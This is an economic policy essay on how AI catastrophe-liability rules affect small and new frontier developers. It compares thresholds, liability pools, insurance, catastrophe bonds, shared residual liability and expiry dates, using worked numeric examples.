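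### Thresholds and the jump in cost

A firm that crosses Illinois's $500 million revenue line takes on all the main duties at once. Lawmakers could instead phase in the cost. A fee that started at zero for a firm with $250 million in revenue and rose steadily to $5 million at $750 million would take one cent of each extra dollar of revenue. A firm that makes ten cents of profit on each extra dollar would keep nine, so it would still want to grow. The state would collect less from mid-sized firms, and some duties, such as audits, are harder to scale down than a fee, though a regulator could require a full audit every other year.

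A threshold based on compute could also hurt new entrants. The one in the Future of Life Institute's model bill could make a start-up strictly liable for catastrophes before it had sold anything. The full text, Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), exempts investors from liability if they don't manage model development, which would make it easier for the start-up to raise money. The bill doesn't require insurance, so victims could still collect only what the start-up owned.

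### A pool of five firms

Price-Anderson charges every large reactor the same amount after an accident. The same rule could hurt new entrants in an AI liability pool. Suppose four large firms and a small firm that can pay at most $1 billion must together raise $10 billion. Equal shares of $2 billion would bankrupt the small firm, and victims would receive at most $9 billion unless the large firms made up the difference.

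The pool could instead divide the bill in proportion to some measure of each firm, such as revenue. The fifth firm would then owe

$10 billion × 0.1 ÷ (4 × 50 + 0.1) ≈ $5 million,

and each large firm about $2.5 billion. All five would pay the same 5% of a year's revenue.

Revenue is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Suppose the fifth firm had a model as capable as its rivals' but only $1 million in revenue, because it had just finished training the model or gave it away. It would owe about $50,000, even though its model might do as much damage as one with a billion users. A pool that charges by revenue in effect insures such a developer at its competitors' expense.

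A charge based on compute would apply to this developer, since training comes before sales. The amount depends on which compute the pool counts. The table assumes that the fifth firm spends $140 million a year on computing for its models and that each large firm spends $20 billion. It also assumes that the fifth firm's largest training run is a tenth the size of a large firm's, and that assessors put its risk at a fifth of a large firm's.

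| Basis for the shares | Fifth firm owes | Each large firm owes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Revenue | $5 million | $2.5 billion |
| All spending on computing | $17 million | $2.5 billion |
| Largest training run | $244 million | $2.4 billion |
| Assessed hazard | $476 million | $2.4 billion |

The fifth firm could probably survive any of these charges except the equal one, but the last two exceed two years of its revenue. The pool's choice of basis makes little financial difference to the large firms, though they may have a competitive reason to resist one that spares entrants.

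Under a fee based on compute, a careful developer and a careless one would also pay the same for the same amount of compute, and a small model trained on the output of a large one can be dangerous even if its training took little compute. A fee based on assessed hazard would match the actual risk most closely, if anyone could assess it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) suggests surveying experts, including AI developers, to set fees for a compulsory government indemnity. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward honesty by favoring answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. An entrant might still object to a fee based partly on its competitors' opinion of its model.

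Any pool in the United States would have few members. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten. With ten members, equal shares in the example would be $1 billion each, which would still take everything the small firm had.

### Public help with evaluations

If a charge is based on hazard, assessors must decide how to rate models that nobody has tested. If they presume that an untested model is dangerous, an entrant that can't afford the tests pays the highest rate, but if they presume it is safe, developers have a reason not to look for dangers.

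The government could solve this by running the tests itself or paying for them. Free tests would help entrants most, even if every firm could use them. A partial subsidy might achieve nothing, because the small firm in the earlier example gains from full immunity only if someone else pays more than $4 million of the $5 million cost. At $4 million each, subsidizing 20 such firms would cost $80 million a year. Taxpayers would be paying to bring firms into a scheme that limits what victims can collect. That spending is easier to defend if the tests find dangers the firms would otherwise have missed.

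Legal protection that is easy to obtain could also encourage testing. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, a policy essay from Andreessen Horowitz, proposes protecting developers from liability for the report when they promptly report a model's failure to a federal agency. A start-up without a legal department would probably value this protection more than Google would.

### Suppliers and open-weight publishers

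Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies* describes industries in which many small firms make the final product, depend on suppliers of general-purpose parts, and may not survive an uninsured accident. A law can protect the small firms by making the supplier liable to victims. If it protects the supplier instead, victims can recover only what the small firms own.

Tsalidis's bill would make the frontier developer liable to victims of catastrophes. It would exempt deployers, cloud companies, makers of software tools and accredited universities from this new liability, though other laws would still apply to them. It would also ban contracts that pass the developer's losses to customers, a protection that matters most to start-ups with little power to negotiate.

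The developer can still pass on the cost by charging its business customers more for access. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), making the developer liable can therefore leave everyone's profits and safety spending unchanged. Even then, a small deployer may be better off. The large developer in the example could cover its expected cost of $100 million a year by raising prices 0.2%. A deployer that buys $1 million of access a year would pay an extra $2,000 and no longer risk losing its business in a suit under the new rule.

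In its essay, Andreessen Horowitz argues that each defendant should owe damages only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole amount from any defendant, who then has to recover the others' shares from them. Andreessen Horowitz says start-ups need the change most, and this argument has some merit for ordinary claims. Under the proposed rule, a start-up that was 10% at fault for $100 million of damage would owe $10 million, even if the other defendants were bankrupt.

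Limiting each firm's liability to its own share of the blame could mainly benefit the incumbent in a catastrophe. Suppose a court blames a small firm and a large developer equally for $10 billion of damage, and the small firm can pay only $1 billion before going bankrupt. Under joint liability, the developer owes victims the remaining $9 billion. If each firm owes only its own half, the developer pays $5 billion and victims lose the other $4 billion. The small firm goes bankrupt either way, but it might still benefit indirectly, because a developer is more willing to supply customers when it doesn't have to pay for their mistakes.

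For open-weight publishers, the same essay proposes presuming that the user is liable for what a model produces on request, unless the developer is clearly responsible. This would help publishers of any size, but many of the users who cause serious harm will be criminals with no money to pay damages. Tsalidis's bill limits publishers' liability to five years, but this removes little of the risk because better models will probably have replaced the published one by then.

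A safe harbor's conditions may still exclude these open-weight publishers, since Ball observes that a developer can always protect a closed model more strongly than an open one. If a certifier requires the best available safeguards, no open-weight model will qualify. It could instead require the best safeguards possible for an open-weight release. Careful publishers could then qualify, but the certifier would be accepting more risk from them than from their closed competitors.

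### An expiry date

Andreessen Horowitz also suggests experiments that give developers temporary, conditional relief from particular liability rules while the government collects evidence. An expiry date makes a mistake easier to undo, because the relief ends unless lawmakers extend it. But expiry dates also tend to favor firms that are already large.

If the $20 billion cap lasted five years, a large firm would save an expected $400 million. A start-up that needed ten years to become large would save nothing, since the cap would end before it had $20 billion to lose. Lawmakers could instead start a five-year period when each firm releases its first frontier model. Today's leaders would then lose protection first, and a firm that entered in 2032 would keep it until 2037. People harmed by new firms would bear any losses above the cap, and the law would need a rule to stop old firms from getting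 another five years under new names.

The wording of an expiry date also matters to open-weight publishers. If liability protection ends for all accidents after a certain date, a closed developer can shut its model down the day before, but an open-weight publisher can't recall the copies. Protecting any model released before the date would solve this, though some copies could remain in use, and their publisher protected, for many years.

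### Shared residual liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe that cost more than it could pay, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. The proposal is based on state funds through which surviving insurance companies pay the customers of one that fails. Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from its compute, the number of parameters in its models and its AI revenue. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, similarly charges banks according to a formula that combines several measures of risk.

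In the five-firm example, if the small firm caused the $100 billion accident, it would lose its $1 billion and each large firm would pay $24.75 billion. Victims would be paid in full, and the small firm wouldn't have had to prove beforehand that it could cover any damages. If a large firm caused the same accident, it would pay the full $100 billion itself.

This is generous to entrants unless a large firm has an accident it can't pay for. After a $1 trillion accident, a large firm would pay $500 billion and the other firms would owe the rest. If they split it by revenue, the small firm would owe $333 million, a third of its wealth, for an accident it didn't cause. If they split it by largest training run, the small firm would owe $16 billion. A limit on each firm's payment, like the one in the Price-Anderson Act, would prevent such large bills but leave some victims unpaid.

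The trigger also matters. Friedman prefers that a firm exhaust its own money first, because a firm that expects its competitors to pay has less reason to be careful. But the article considers exceptions for a developer whose failure would do wider harm, such as one close to a safety breakthrough. Such exceptions would more likely go to OpenAI than to a start-up. The trigger could also be a fixed amount. At $10 billion, the large firm in the $100 billion accident would pay a tenth of the damage and pass on the rest, and the small firm would owe about $60 million. A trigger set at half of a firm's ability to pay would treat firms of different sizes more evenly.

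Friedman's main argument is that firms that might have to pay for each other's disasters will watch each other. The small firm's risk would cost each large firm an expected $25 million or so a year, so the large firms would have reason to share safety tools with the small one. That would save the entrant some expensive research. But the large firms also compete with the entrant, and Friedman would let them negotiate safety practices and audits together, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. They could demand safeguards that only they can afford and truthfully say that they were protecting themselves. The scheme would be safer for entrants if a public body approved those demands and set each firm's share.

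### Chen and Hua's model

Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, study products such as self-driving cars, where both the AI and its human user can make mistakes that hurt other people. The AI can also cause so much harm that making the company pay for all of it is impractical. The company chooses how much the product does without a human and how much to spend on safety research.

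Because the company won't pay in full for a disaster, it makes the product too autonomous. Chen and Hua find that the law can correct this by charging the company more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents, which can benefit society even if it reduces research. A well-designed liability rule can produce the best level of both autonomy and research when the research lowers the AI's risk in general, but not when it targets only extreme risk. This is probably because preventing a disaster doesn't reduce ordinary claims, so a higher charge on those claims doesn't encourage that research. In the later version in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulations limiting extreme risk can work better than liability in that case.

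These safety results also have consequences for entry. Suppose ordinary claims cost every firm 1% of its revenue and the law adds a fifth to each award. A firm with $100 million in revenue would pay an extra $200,000 a year and one with $50 billion would pay an extra $100 million, which is 0.2% of revenue in both cases. Unlike an audit, the surcharge has no fixed cost. It would still hurt a small firm that lost one big case, since a $50 million award would become $60 million.

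Like a pool based on revenue, the surcharge would collect nothing from a developer with a dangerous model and no customers, because that developer has no ordinary claims. Regulation could cover that developer, but it would bring back the costs of tests and audits, which burden small firms most. Chen and Hua's conclusion about extreme risk is therefore less favorable to entrants than their conclusion about ordinary accidents.

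### Entry against compensation

Exempting small firms makes it easier for them to enter the market but leaves the victims of their accidents largely uncompensated. Those victims are better protected if firms must prove they can pay for damage, but this requirement shuts out firms without the money. In the example, the small firm creates $99 million a year in expected damage that it could never pay for, and the terms of the law determine who bears that loss.

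| Rule | Who bears the $99 million |
|---|---|
| Exempt small firms | Victims |
| Require proof of ability to pay | The firm, or nobody if it stays out of the market |
| Share unpaid damages among developers | The large firms, at about $25 million each |
| Provide government cover below cost | Taxpayers |

Supporters of an exemption can point out that even a small effect on prices could make a new competitor worth $99 million a year. The four large firms together sell $200 billion a year, so if one entrant pushed their prices down by 0.05%, customers would save $100 million. An entrant might also develop safer methods that the leaders had neglected. And if risk grows with sales, the small firm's expected damage is a tiny fraction of $99 million.

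Supporters of proof can answer that customers and victims are different people, and that a slightly cheaper subscription doesn't help someone whose family has died in an epidemic. If ten such firms entered, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one caused a $100 billion disaster within a decade. The tax that Viscusi and Zeckhauser propose on expected damage beyond a firm's means would cost the small firm $99 million a year, almost all of its revenue.

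The cost of proving ability to pay depends on what proof the law accepts. Trout suggests compulsory catastrophe insurance with at least $2 billion of cover. Based on conversations with insurers, he expects annual premiums of roughly 6% to 10% of the amount insured for policies of a few hundred million dollars, and no ordinary market for policies much above $500 million. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, which is more than the small firm's revenue and at most 0.4% of a large firm's.

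If developers didn't set up the jointly owned insurer that Trout prefers, the government could force insurance companies to create one together. The law would bar developers from insuring themselves through subsidiaries, because if the largest developers did so, the others would have nobody to share a pool with. If the requirement applied to smaller developers, it could vary with how much they do. An insurer owned by developers would be cheaper, since it returns its surplus to members. But Trout suggests that members might lend it engineers, who could then inspect a competitor.

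AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds to cover what insurers won't. Investors earn interest on the bonds but lose their money if the disaster happens. A poor firm could use one to prove that it could pay. But if investors wanted a return five percentage points above the safe rate, $1 billion of cover would cost $50 million a year, half the small firm's revenue.

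Lawmakers could reduce the conflict between easing entry and ensuring that firms can pay for the harm they cause. They could base exemptions from proof-of-funds requirements on what a firm's models can do instead of how much the firm earns. A company selling software that reads X-rays could then enter without proving that it could pay for the damage from an epidemic. A start-up whose model could help someone cause an epidemic would still have to raise that money or get it from taxpayers or competitors.
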